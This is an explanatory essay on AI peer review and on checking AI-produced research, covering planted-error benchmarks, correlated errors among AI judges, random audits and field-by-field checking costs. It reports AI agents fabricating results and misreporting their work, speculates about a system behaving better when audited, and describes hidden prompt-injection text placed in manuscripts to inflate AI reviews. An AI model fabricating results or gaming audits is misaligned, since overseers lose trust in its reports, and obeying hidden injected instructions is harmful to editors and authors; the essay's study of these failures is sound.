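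Two comparisons at medical journals had opposite results. Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that the human reports made more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT's. The AI reports also had less on interpretation and originality, according to a summary in *Just Ask the Model*. In the cardiology study, *AI as a peer reviewer*, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews AI had written. They preferred reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini to the human ones on five of seven criteria.

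The two studies may not conflict, because one examined what the reports contained and the other asked editors how good they were. A well-organised report can be rated highly even if it covers less. A preliminary study at the BMJ Group, *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions* by Alahdab, Franco and colleagues, has the same weakness because it also relies on an editor's ratings. The editor rated AI reviews well above human ones for identifying strengths and weaknesses, but the study covered only five submissions and mostly used models that are now at least two generations out of date.

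### Finding planted errors

Planted errors give a clearer test, because the experimenters know what is wrong with each paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors into 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and were of four types: misrepresented citations, inconsistent numbers, faulty mathematics, and general problems such as an abstract that contradicts the results. Each altered copy contained one error of each type, and the reviewers also received an unaltered copy of every paper.

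The researchers gave three models a one-sentence request for a referee report, then a long prompt with detailed checking instructions. They also tested Skepthical, their own system, which combines several models with software that runs calculations and retrieves the cited papers. The table gives the percentage of errors that each model or system found, broken down by the four error types for astrophysics only.

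| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
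| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |

An editor who asks for "an AI review" could get a system that finds most of the errors or one that finds about a tenth of them. The prompt matters a lot for the weaker models. In astrophysics, citation errors were the hardest type to find, because a reviewer often has to open the cited paper to see that the authors have misdescribed it. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can use tools, could download papers but never did. Skepthical is designed so that it must download them, and it found far more of the citation errors.

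Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found less than 3% of the errors. One of them had learned from about 79,000 human reviews. Its small size is probably part of the reason it found so few, but the result supports Teo and colleagues' point that a system can learn to write like a referee without learning to check a paper.

False alarms were fairly rare. The false-positive rate is the share of a system's complaints about the clean papers that the adjudicators, mostly AI models, judged clearly false. It was below 9% in astrophysics for every system apart from the two small models, but 11.5% to 22.7% in machine learning for the three models with the long prompt. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Among the stronger systems, 30% of the mathematics complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

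Biswas and colleagues ran a similar test of the AAAI system, using 783 faults that a language model had inserted into published papers. The system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. It caught 76% of the faults in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. The stage devoted to significance had found 53% of the significance faults, so the final review left out some that the system had already found.

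Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of the 1,164 contradictions in their benchmark, and the readers judged that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. An AI reviewer might notice such a mismatch without understanding the science. Human referees were also not given the altered papers in either of these benchmarks. The *BMJ* reviewers who found 29% of major errors were looking for different errors in different papers, so we cannot tell from these figures how far ahead the AI systems are, although a rate of 60% to 80% would be remarkable for a person.

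Torres (2026), in *No. 030* of the newsletter The Hallway Track, describes Deep Review, a Google tool that looks for mathematical errors, logical gaps and unsupported claims. Google released it to the public in October 2026, after an earlier version had processed more than 15,000 submissions in pilots at STOC, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR. On a benchmark of 29 known errors in proofs from 26 papers, the tool found 26 errors (89.7%), while a single prompt to Google's Gemini model found 16. With so few errors in the benchmark, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%.

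Users in the pilots also reported that the system had challenged correct proofs. Suppose a journal receives 100 proofs, ten of them wrong, and a tool catches nine of the ten but also objects to 15 of the 90 correct ones. The editor then has 24 objections, 15 of them mistaken, and one wrong proof has passed. Specialists still have to settle each objection, though that is far less work than refereeing 100 papers from scratch.

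### Verdicts that change with the model and the prompt

AI reviewers are less dependable at turning a list of faults into a decision. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, summarises an experiment in which four models reviewed 200 papers already published in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Three quarters of the reviews recommended major revision or rejection, with the share ranging from 17.5% to 100% depending on the model. A model that recommends major revision for every paper doesn't help an editor choose between them, although many of these papers presumably did need it when they were first submitted. The researchers also planted one specialised flaw in each paper, and the models found between 17% and 60.5% of these flaws.

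Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. In an experiment by Bastien Le Guellec and Su Hwan Kim, described by Torres (2026) in *No. 034*, four models again reviewed 200 published papers. One added sentence told them that the authors had already revised the manuscript once. Acceptances rose from 4% to 18% overall, and from 15.5% to 68.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If each model reviewed every paper, the other three accepted almost nothing in either condition. A human referee might also be more lenient with a revised paper, but few would change their minds about half of the papers without seeing any revisions.

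Le Guellec and Kim conclude that a reviewer must be accountable for the experiments it requests, and that a language model cannot be. Another experiment can take a laboratory months, and a model faces no consequences for requesting it. Anonymous human referees are not very accountable to authors either, but an editor knows who they are, can ask them to defend a request, and can stop inviting them.

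AI reviewers have trouble weighing faults even where their verdicts have some predictive value. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge papers from two finance meetings. The model's judgements of correctness and exposition helped predict which papers the three leading finance journals would publish, but its judgements of originality and significance added nothing to the prediction. Newer models may do better, though the comments at AAAI suggest that the problem persisted in late 2025.

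Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Some have put instructions to write a favourable review in their manuscripts, in text that software can read but people cannot see. Li and colleagues tested this on their 12 models and found that simple hidden instructions could raise low-scoring papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases, though some model families resisted much better than others. ICLR now treats such instructions as research misconduct. That may deter authors who have a reputation to lose, but conferences still have to find the hidden text, and the danger is greatest when only the model reads the paper.

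### Undisclosed use by human referees

Many referees already use AI without telling anyone. Li and colleagues cite a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes an AI-text detector, that about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were written entirely by AI. Outside computer science, nearly 40% of reviews at the management journal *Organization Science* show some AI-generated text, according to the peer-review newsletter Scalene. The ICLR and *Organization Science* figures are rough because they depend on detectors, which can mistake human writing for AI writing and the reverse.

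A referee who secretly uses a chatbot probably gets a worse review than a conference could get by using AI openly. AAAI's system worked in separate stages, used tools and checked its own draft, whereas a hurried referee may type one sentence and paste in the paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed almost nine errors in ten when prompted that way. The referee may also breach the authors' confidentiality. An editor who receives three reports under three names will assume that three people read the paper, when perhaps only one did and the same model wrote the other two reports.

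Hidden AI use also makes comparisons between AI and human reviewers harder to interpret. Several studies that measure agreement use the ICLR 2026 reviews as their human standard. If Pangram's estimate is roughly right, AI wrote about a fifth of those reviews, so some of the measured agreement is between language models. King and Worthington's collection is less affected because many of its reviews date from before ChatGPT.

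## Whether AI checks of AI results are independent

If two AI reviewers each find 70% of the errors in the papers they read, together they will find 91% only if their checks are independent, which means that when one misses an error, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it too. The second reviewer would then catch 70% of the errors the first had missed. If both miss exactly the same errors, together they still find only 70%, and the second review makes an editor more confident without making the papers more reliable.

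Most pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between. Suppose each misses a share *m* of the errors, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 for independent checkers and 1 for checkers that always miss the same errors. The share of errors that both miss is

*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is what independent checkers would both miss by chance, and the second is the extra overlap. Take 1,000 results of which 100 are wrong, and let *m* be 0.3. One checker alone lets 30 errors through. Two checkers that never object to a correct result give these outcomes:

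| Correlation of misses (*r*) | Errors that both miss | Share of accepted results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | about 15 | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | about 22 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 30 | 3.2% |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker removes only about 8 of the 30 remaining errors, where an independent one would remove 21.

Some correlation between checkers is unavoidable because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. If half of the errors are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, and half are hard and each misses 55%, then the misses of two checkers with nothing else in common will have a correlation of about 0.3. Human referees have this problem too. The added worry with AI is that models may share blind spots that have little to do with difficulty, because developers train them on similar text with similar methods.

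Shared blind spots also matter when there is only one checker. The errors left in a result produced by a model are the ones that model failed to detect, and a similar model will probably miss a larger share of them than of errors that someone planted.

### How often models err together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

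Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. They also showed that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. For example, a large Qwen model, from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of the answers a large Llama model, from Meta, gave to the same questions. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with 51% correct against the small Qwen model's 41%.

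These models are old now, and agreeing on a wrong answer is not quite the same as *r*. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured *r* directly for newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers, on 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On a second dataset, where the models did much worse, the correlation was 0.60. The 0.6 in the table is therefore realistic, at least for this kind of task.

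Correlation between checkers matters more as they improve. If two checkers each miss 8% of errors, independent ones would both miss 0.64%, but checkers with a correlation of 0.56 would both miss about 4.8%. Most errors that get past two good checkers do so because the checkers tend to miss the same ones. Using a second checker from another company hardly helps, since Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models.

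Larger panels have the same weakness. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. A panel of *n* judges with average correlation *r* carries about as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these errors may have been defensible readings. But the correlation was slightly higher, at 0.44, on another task with fixed right answers. Differences in difficulty explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. By a rough estimate,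 ten people doing the same tasks were equivalent to four to six independent judges.

Adding weaker models, which make different mistakes, lowers the correlation between judges' errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. Its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly more often than the six alone but less often than GPT, Claude and Grok together (93.3%). The small models were wrong about a third of the time, which offset most of the benefit of their independence.

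All these tasks have short answers. For reviews of research papers, the evidence mostly concerns agreement. In their comparison of reviews of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues paired each reviewer's criticisms with those of the others. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of pairs, against 3% for two humans. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had AI systems review 60 ICLR papers. The systems' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human referees' scores. Good reviewers should agree when they are right, so neither study's agreement figure measures shared errors. Still, if the AI systems agreed because they had all recognised the better papers, one would expect their scores to match the human scores more closely, even allowing for human referees' inconsistency.

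### AI-written papers before AI reviewers

AI reviewers also seem to favour papers that AI has written. In the simulation described in *LLM-REVal*, an AI system wrote 100 papers on the same topics as 100 human papers submitted to ICLR. It predicted the results instead of running the experiments, and the researchers made sure the predicted improvements were no larger than those in the matching human papers. Three AI reviewers all gave the AI papers higher average scores, by 0.14 to 0.33 points out of 10. GPT-5.5 scored the AI paper higher in 47% of pairs and the human paper higher in 19%.

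The researchers then gave the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps to human readers who did not know which papers were written by AI. The readers chose the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33% of the time. Because these pairs were picked for their extreme scores, the result is weak evidence about the other 85, but it suggests that the AI reviewers were responding to something other than quality. Style is a likely explanation, since AI reviewers scored papers 0.45 points higher on average after Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite them without any new research.

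AI reviewers' preference for a certain style is more serious because they also struggle to tell real results from invented ones. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers with fabricated results and three other OpenAI models review them. The researchers set the passing score so that the reviewers would accept real papers about as often as ICLR does, 32% of the time. At that score, the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how GPT-5 had presented them. With a more lenient score, they accepted up to 82%. They sometimes raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still gave it an accepting score. When asked only to pick out the fabricated papers from an even mix of real and fabricated ones, they were right 45% to 57% of the time, about what guessing would achieve.

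These reviewers are several generations old and came from the same company as the writer, so a mixed panel of current models would probably do better. Whether human referees would do better is less clear, because they too usually see only the manuscript, and the experiment did not include any.

AI systems also misreport their work without being asked to. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers by three AI agents and found fabrication in 25.6% of those by Claude Code, 41.0% of those by OpenAI's Codex and 82.1% of those by Kimi Code. It defined fabrication broadly, to include invented references, methods that differed from the code and numbers that did not match the logs. Many of these faults are nearly impossible to find without the code and logs, which make them easy to spot. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment by Luo and colleagues that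 tested audits of AI research on a balanced set, where guessing would be about 50% accurate. The audits were 53.7% accurate from the manuscript alone and 81.5% accurate with the files the research had produced.

### Who checks the checker?

A sceptic can object that AI checking leads to an infinite regress. If nobody should accept a result just because a model produced it, then nobody should accept it just because a second model approved it, or because a third model approved the second model's check. Correlated errors strengthen the objection, because each additional model provides less new evidence than the one before.

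The usual reply is that AI results can be checked without relying on a model's opinion. Running a program shows whether it returns the reported number, and reading a cited paper shows whether it contains the claim. Computer algebra can show that two expressions are not equal, and an experiment can fail. In mathematics, a proof assistant can check a whole argument. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system with a simple check of this kind. Before the system may report a result, a program confirms that at least one run of the code succeeded, that every number in the report appears in the code's real output, and that the data came from a file. The program rejects any result that fails one of these tests, however plausible it looks.

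Checks like these help. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code, which used the same model and instructions but could run programs. In astrophysics papers, Claude Code found 91% of the planted errors in numbers, while the model alone found 79%. For planted errors in mathematics, the figures were 71% and 55%. Claude Code did no better on general problems, such as an abstract that contradicts the results, where there is little to compute. Tools also add little when the model already has the information. In machine-learning papers, the system that had to retrieve every cited paper found 53% of the citation errors, while systems that didn't have to found up to 60%, apparently because the models knew that literature well.

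However, the reply only shortens the regress. A model usually decides what to compute and translates the paper's claim into code, and it may test the wrong equation. A number that really came from running a program can still be wrong if the program is faulty. Even tests written by people can be faulty. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) used scientists' numerical tests to judge an AI system that checks scientific code. A reading of 20 of the system's complaints about code that had passed those tests found real differences between the code and its instructions, instructions that contradicted themselves, and tests too weak to tell different outputs apart.

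Science has accepted a similar regress in human refereeing, where nobody referees the referees. A second check can be useful without giving certainty, and it is more useful if it fails for different reasons from the first. In the example of 100 wrong results, adding a second AI reviewer with a 70% detection rate and a correlation of 0.6 with the first leaves about 22 errors undetected. The *BMJ*'s referees found only 29% of major errors, but if one of them missed errors independently of the first AI reviewer, the two together would leave about 21 undetected (0.3 × 0.71 × 100). A much worse checker can therefore be just as useful if it is independent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because some errors are hard for both people and models to find.

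The mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) describes a sensible way to use correlated checkers in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them to find what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as independent confirmation, but their objections often save him time. An objection is useful even if the models resemble each other, because it points to a particular step he can examine.

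### Random audits

When there are too many results to check, people can thoroughly check a random sample and use it to estimate how reliable the rest are. Suppose auditors examine *n* randomly chosen results and find no errors. If a share *p* of all the results were wrong, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If auditors check 300 results and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the results are wrong. If they find one error, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

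The number of audits needed depends on how much certainty people want and hardly at all on how many results there are. Three hundred clean audits support the same upper bound on the error rate for 10,000 results as for a million, so audits can keep up with AI in a way that full review cannot. Audits also reveal errors that AI reviewers share. When two AI reviewers with a correlation of 0.6 have both approved a set of results, about 2.3% of those results are wrong, and an audit of 300 would be expected to find about seven errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

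AI judges can replace only some of this human work. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, statistical corrections can at most halve the amount of trusted data needed.

Auditing a sample can estimate a collection's error rate, but it doesn't remove errors outside the sample. If specialists had audited a random 100 of OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts at 20 hours each, the work would have taken 2,000 hours, compared with about 14,000 to read them all once. Finding no errors would have put an upper bound of about 3% on the error rate. But the sample would have had only a 36% chance of including any of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew.

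Auditing a small sample is a poor safeguard against errors that are rare but grave. If one AI-recommended drug dose in 10,000 is lethal, an audit of 300 doses has a 97% chance of finding no lethal ones. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 would take 30,000 checks without finding a lethal dose. Auditors can partly compensate by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do the most harm.

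The rule of three also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. If they recognise only 60%, 300 clean checks limit the error rate to about 1.7%. The limit rises to about 3.4% if they do no better than the *BMJ*'s referees. For results that no auditor understands, a clean audit may be no evidence of a low error rate. Planting known errors in the sample would show how well auditors recognise errors, at least of the kinds people know how to plant.

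Finally, the audited results have to be typical of the rest. Idrissi points out that a system may perform differently after an update, on a new subject or on problems that people select in a new way, so audits have to continue for as long as people rely on it. A system that could tell when it was being audited might also work more carefully or otherwise behave better during audits, and its clean record would then be weak evidence about its ordinary work. Auditors can make this harder by drawing the sample only after the system has submitted everything and can no longer change it. That does not help if the system can predict which kinds of results they will choose.

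## Which fields allow cheap checking

Auditors can save work by checking only a sample, but how long each check takes still depends on the claim. A computer can confirm some mathematical discoveries in under a second. Directly checking a claim that a childhood treatment prevents heart disease in middle age takes decades, however many scientists work on it.

Checking takes time, money, equipment and human judgement. Extra people or faster machines can shorten the work, but they usually can't shorten the waiting, such as the sleeping drug's four weeks of treatment. Trained people have to decide what the evidence shows, and their hours add up even on small questions. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), experts took an average of 23 minutes to assess one predicted recipe for making a material. At that rate,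 1,000 recipes would take one expert almost ten working weeks.

Checks also differ in how often they settle a claim. The cost per settled claim is the cost of one check divided by the share of claims it settles. A $600 measurement that settles nine claims in ten is therefore better value than a $100 measurement that settles one in ten, because it costs about $667 per settled claim instead of $1,000.

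### Hard to find, easy to check

The easiest claims to check are those whose answers take enormous effort to find but almost none to confirm. One example is factoring RSA numbers, each of which is the product of two large primes and was published as a challenge to find those primes. A widely used form of encryption relies on this being hard. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) reports that Eric Lu announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Claude, using idle graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026).

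Weis had used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to GPUs. The run that factored RSA-896 took ten days and used about as much computing as one GPU could do in 30 years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Checking the result takes one multiplication. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) prints the number and its two 135-digit factors. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, which ends in 391, as RSA-896 does. That tests only the last three digits, but a computer can multiply the full factors in far less than a millisecond.

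Multiplying the factors shows whether they are right, regardless of who found them or how. Readers still have to rely on Weis for how long the search took and how much of the work Claude did.

The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps made of polynomials. Such a map takes each point in space to another point, and its Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks the space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two different points can never end up in the same place. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, who later released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced a counterexample that he had found with Claude Fable:

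F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),  y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The determinant is −2 everywhere, which computer algebra can confirm immediately. Yet F maps three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0). One is (0, 0, −1/4), where nearly every term vanishes. Another is (1, −3/2, 13/2), where 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first coordinate of F is (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(1/4) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. A similar calculation gives 0 for the other two coordinates.

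Finding F was much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Terence Tao explains that for a map of this size about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. A brute-force search would almost certainly have failed. Several people verified the map by computer on the day of the announcement, including Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

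Mathematicians call evidence like the prime factors or the three points a certificate, because it lets anyone confirm the answer without repeating the search. The Jacobian conjecture had such a short certificate only because it was false, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about all polynomial maps. The two-dimensional version is still open, and if it is true, mathematicians will need a proof, since no single example can establish it. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis took 17 million lines, so the effort needed to check a result varies greatly even within mathematics.

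### From minutes to decades

Few claims outside mathematics come with a certificate, but programmers replacing a trusted program have something close to one. They can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Torres mentions a biology program whose running time on one dataset fell from 15 hours to 15 minutes after AI agents rewrote it. Comparing the two versions on that dataset would take about 15 hours, since the old one has to finish too. A perfect match would show that the new program reproduces the old one's results, including any mistakes.

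Rerunning the analysis of shared data also takes little effort, but it can miss coding errors, and finding those requires reading the code. Torres reports an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science, in which 85% were computationally reproducible and 26 contained substantive coding errors. At least nine or ten articles must therefore have been reproducible despite having such errors.

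Robots can take over much of the physical work in laboratories. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes a system that can make and test an estimated 216 thin-film devices, such as solar cells, in a working day. The table ranks common kinds of claims by how long they take to check. Times given without an example are rough estimates.

| Claim | Usual check | Time | What the check may leave open |
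|---|---|---|---|
| Factorization or counterexample | Compute and compare | Under a second | How anyone found it |
| Proof in a formal language | Run a proof assistant | Seconds to hours; about a day for the Riemann hypothesis | Whether the formal statement means what people think |
| Software with a trusted older version | Run both on the same inputs | Minutes to hours; about 15 hours in Torres's example | Untested inputs and shared mistakes |
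| Analysis of shared data | Rerun and read the code | Hours to weeks | Whether the data are sound |
| Laboratory assay | Repeat the measurement | Hours to weeks; 216 devices a day on one automated line | Whether the effect occurs outside the laboratory |
| New material | Make it and identify its structure | Days to weeks, sometimes followed by years of dispute | Whether a known material explains the data |
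| Medical treatment | Randomised trial | Months to years | Rare or late harms |
| Ecological or long-run social effect | Follow ecosystems or people | Years to decades | Whether it would happen elsewhere |
| Event in the past | Look for new traces | No fixed time; 11 years for the dinosaurs' asteroid | Whether the traces have survived |

Waiting takes up more of the checking time in fields towards the bottom of the table. Researchers on the Perry Preschool Project, which began in Michigan in 1962, had to wait until the children were 40 to learn how preschool affected their earnings at that age, and by then preschools had changed. Nobody can rerun the past, but researchers can test a claim about it by looking for traces it predicts. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. Geologists did not identify a crater of the right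 age and size in Mexico until 1991, mostly because they had not known where to look.

### The A-Lab dispute

AI has predicted millions of stable crystal structures, but chemists had made only several hundred of them when *From prediction to realization* appeared. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, is meant to close this gap. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products, while software chooses the recipes and interprets the measurements. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The laboratory ran 353 experiments, about 21 a day.

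The dispute was about what the robots had made. A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a beam scatters off a powder and produces peaks that depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software then compared the measured pattern with the one expected from the target. Each element in the targets had its own positions in the crystal, but in real compounds two metals often share positions at random, and chemists may have known the disordered version of a target for decades.

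The compound Mg₃NiO₄ is an example. The predicted, ordered crystal should produce an extra peak that the measured pattern lacks. The sample's repeating unit had a measured width of 4.203 ångströms. This matches a random mixture of three parts magnesium oxide (4.214) to one part nickel oxide (4.172), which should have a width of (3 × 4.214 + 4.172) ÷ 4, or about 4.203. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the sample was a mixed oxide that chemists had long studied.

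Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and some had more than one. Twenty-four showed no evidence of the predicted order, 18 had a very poor fit to the data, eight had a fitted structure that differed from the predicted one, and three were already in the literature. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

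Their main objection was to the test itself. A good fit shows that the target material could have produced the diffraction pattern, but chemists also have to rule out known materials that fit equally well. Sometimes diffraction can't do that. Tin and antimony, for instance, have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically, so the pattern barely changes if they swap places. Checking such cases takes another instrument and more expert time.

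Szymanski and colleagues' 2026 *Author Correction* explained that by "new" the team had meant only new to A-Lab's prediction platform, and that some of the materials might already have been known. The team's manual reanalysis of the patterns, which reviewers assessed, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found four inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a partly disordered version of the target as a success, so these 36 results do not resolve Leeman and colleagues' objection about novelty. They support the narrower claim that the laboratory usually made something close to its target.

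The synthesis took 17 days, and the correction came more than two years after publication. Some of that delay was avoidable, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, which was slow and gave them poorer data than the original files would have. Even after the dispute, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* still credits A-Lab with the original count of 41 new compounds.

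Automation helps more when the instrument measures exactly what researchers want to know. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes Rainbow, a robotic system that ran 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals to make them emit chosen colours more efficiently. Researchers can check whether a batch glows more efficiently by measuring its light, without having to establish that the crystals are new to science.

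### Drugs judged on survival

Suppose a new drug cuts patients' death rate by a quarter. A trial with two equal groups needs about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting this, according to a standard formula, 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.75)². If 10% of the surviving patients die each year, a trial of 1,000 people takes about four and a half years to reach that number, even if they all enrol on the same day. A trial of 4,000 takes just under a year.

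More funding can shorten a trial by paying for more patients, up to a point. COVID-19 vaccine trials were fast partly because they were large and infections were common. But if a drug starts to damage the heart in its third year of use, a one-year trial will miss it, however many patients are enrolled.

Doctors often avoid the wait by using a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about and changes sooner. Tumour shrinkage, for example, can stand in for survival. In the 1980s doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested the drugs in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. Patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo (63 of 755 compared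 with 26 of 743, after an average of ten months), even though the drugs had improved the surrogate.

Surrogates have a mixed record in cancer too. Chul Kim and Vinay Prasad examined 36 cancer-drug approvals that the US Food and Drug Administration based on surrogates between 2008 and 2012. By 2015, trials had shown longer survival for five and no improvement for 18, and the effect of the other 13 on survival was still unknown. Some of the 18 may still prolong life, because patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer gets worse, which can hide a difference in survival.

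A surrogate that predicts death very well in untreated patients can still mislead, because a drug may improve the surrogate and do harm in another way. To find out whether a surrogate can be trusted, researchers need trials that measure both it and the real outcome, which means waiting for the real outcome at least once. For HIV drugs, such trials supported using the amount of virus in the blood, and regulators now accept it as a measure of benefit. But evidence from one class of drugs may not apply to another, so if AI designs drugs that work in unfamiliar ways, the existing surrogates will be least reliable for the most original ones.

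Simulation is another way to avoid waiting, and materials scientists have tested it. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable. Six formed a structure that at least one database had predicted, but only three of those were clearly new compounds. Ten formed disordered versions, and eleven separated into other substances. The team used one quick method, arc melting, so some of the compounds that failed to form might do so by a slower route.

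Other groups' results range from 15 successes in 16 attempts to none in 15. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest that the most successful group did well because it worked on a family of compounds that chemists already understood. If so, simulation is most reliable for well-understood compounds, where scientists need it least. Scientists can still save a lot of work by using it to choose which candidates to try first.

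### Whether AI advances only where checking is cheap

Many people expect AI to advance mainly in fields near the top of the table. The AI researcher Jason Wei named a version of this idea "verifier's law" in 2025. One reason to expect this is that developers can train a model on millions of problems if a computer can mark the answers. Cheap checks also let users make many attempts and keep the ones that work. If an attempt costs *g* to generate and *c* to check, and succeeds with probability *p*, each confirmed success costs (*g* + *c*) ÷ *p* on average. If an attempt costs $1 to generate and has a 1% chance of success, a confirmed success costs an average of $101 with a one-cent check and about $1 million with a $10,000 laboratory test.

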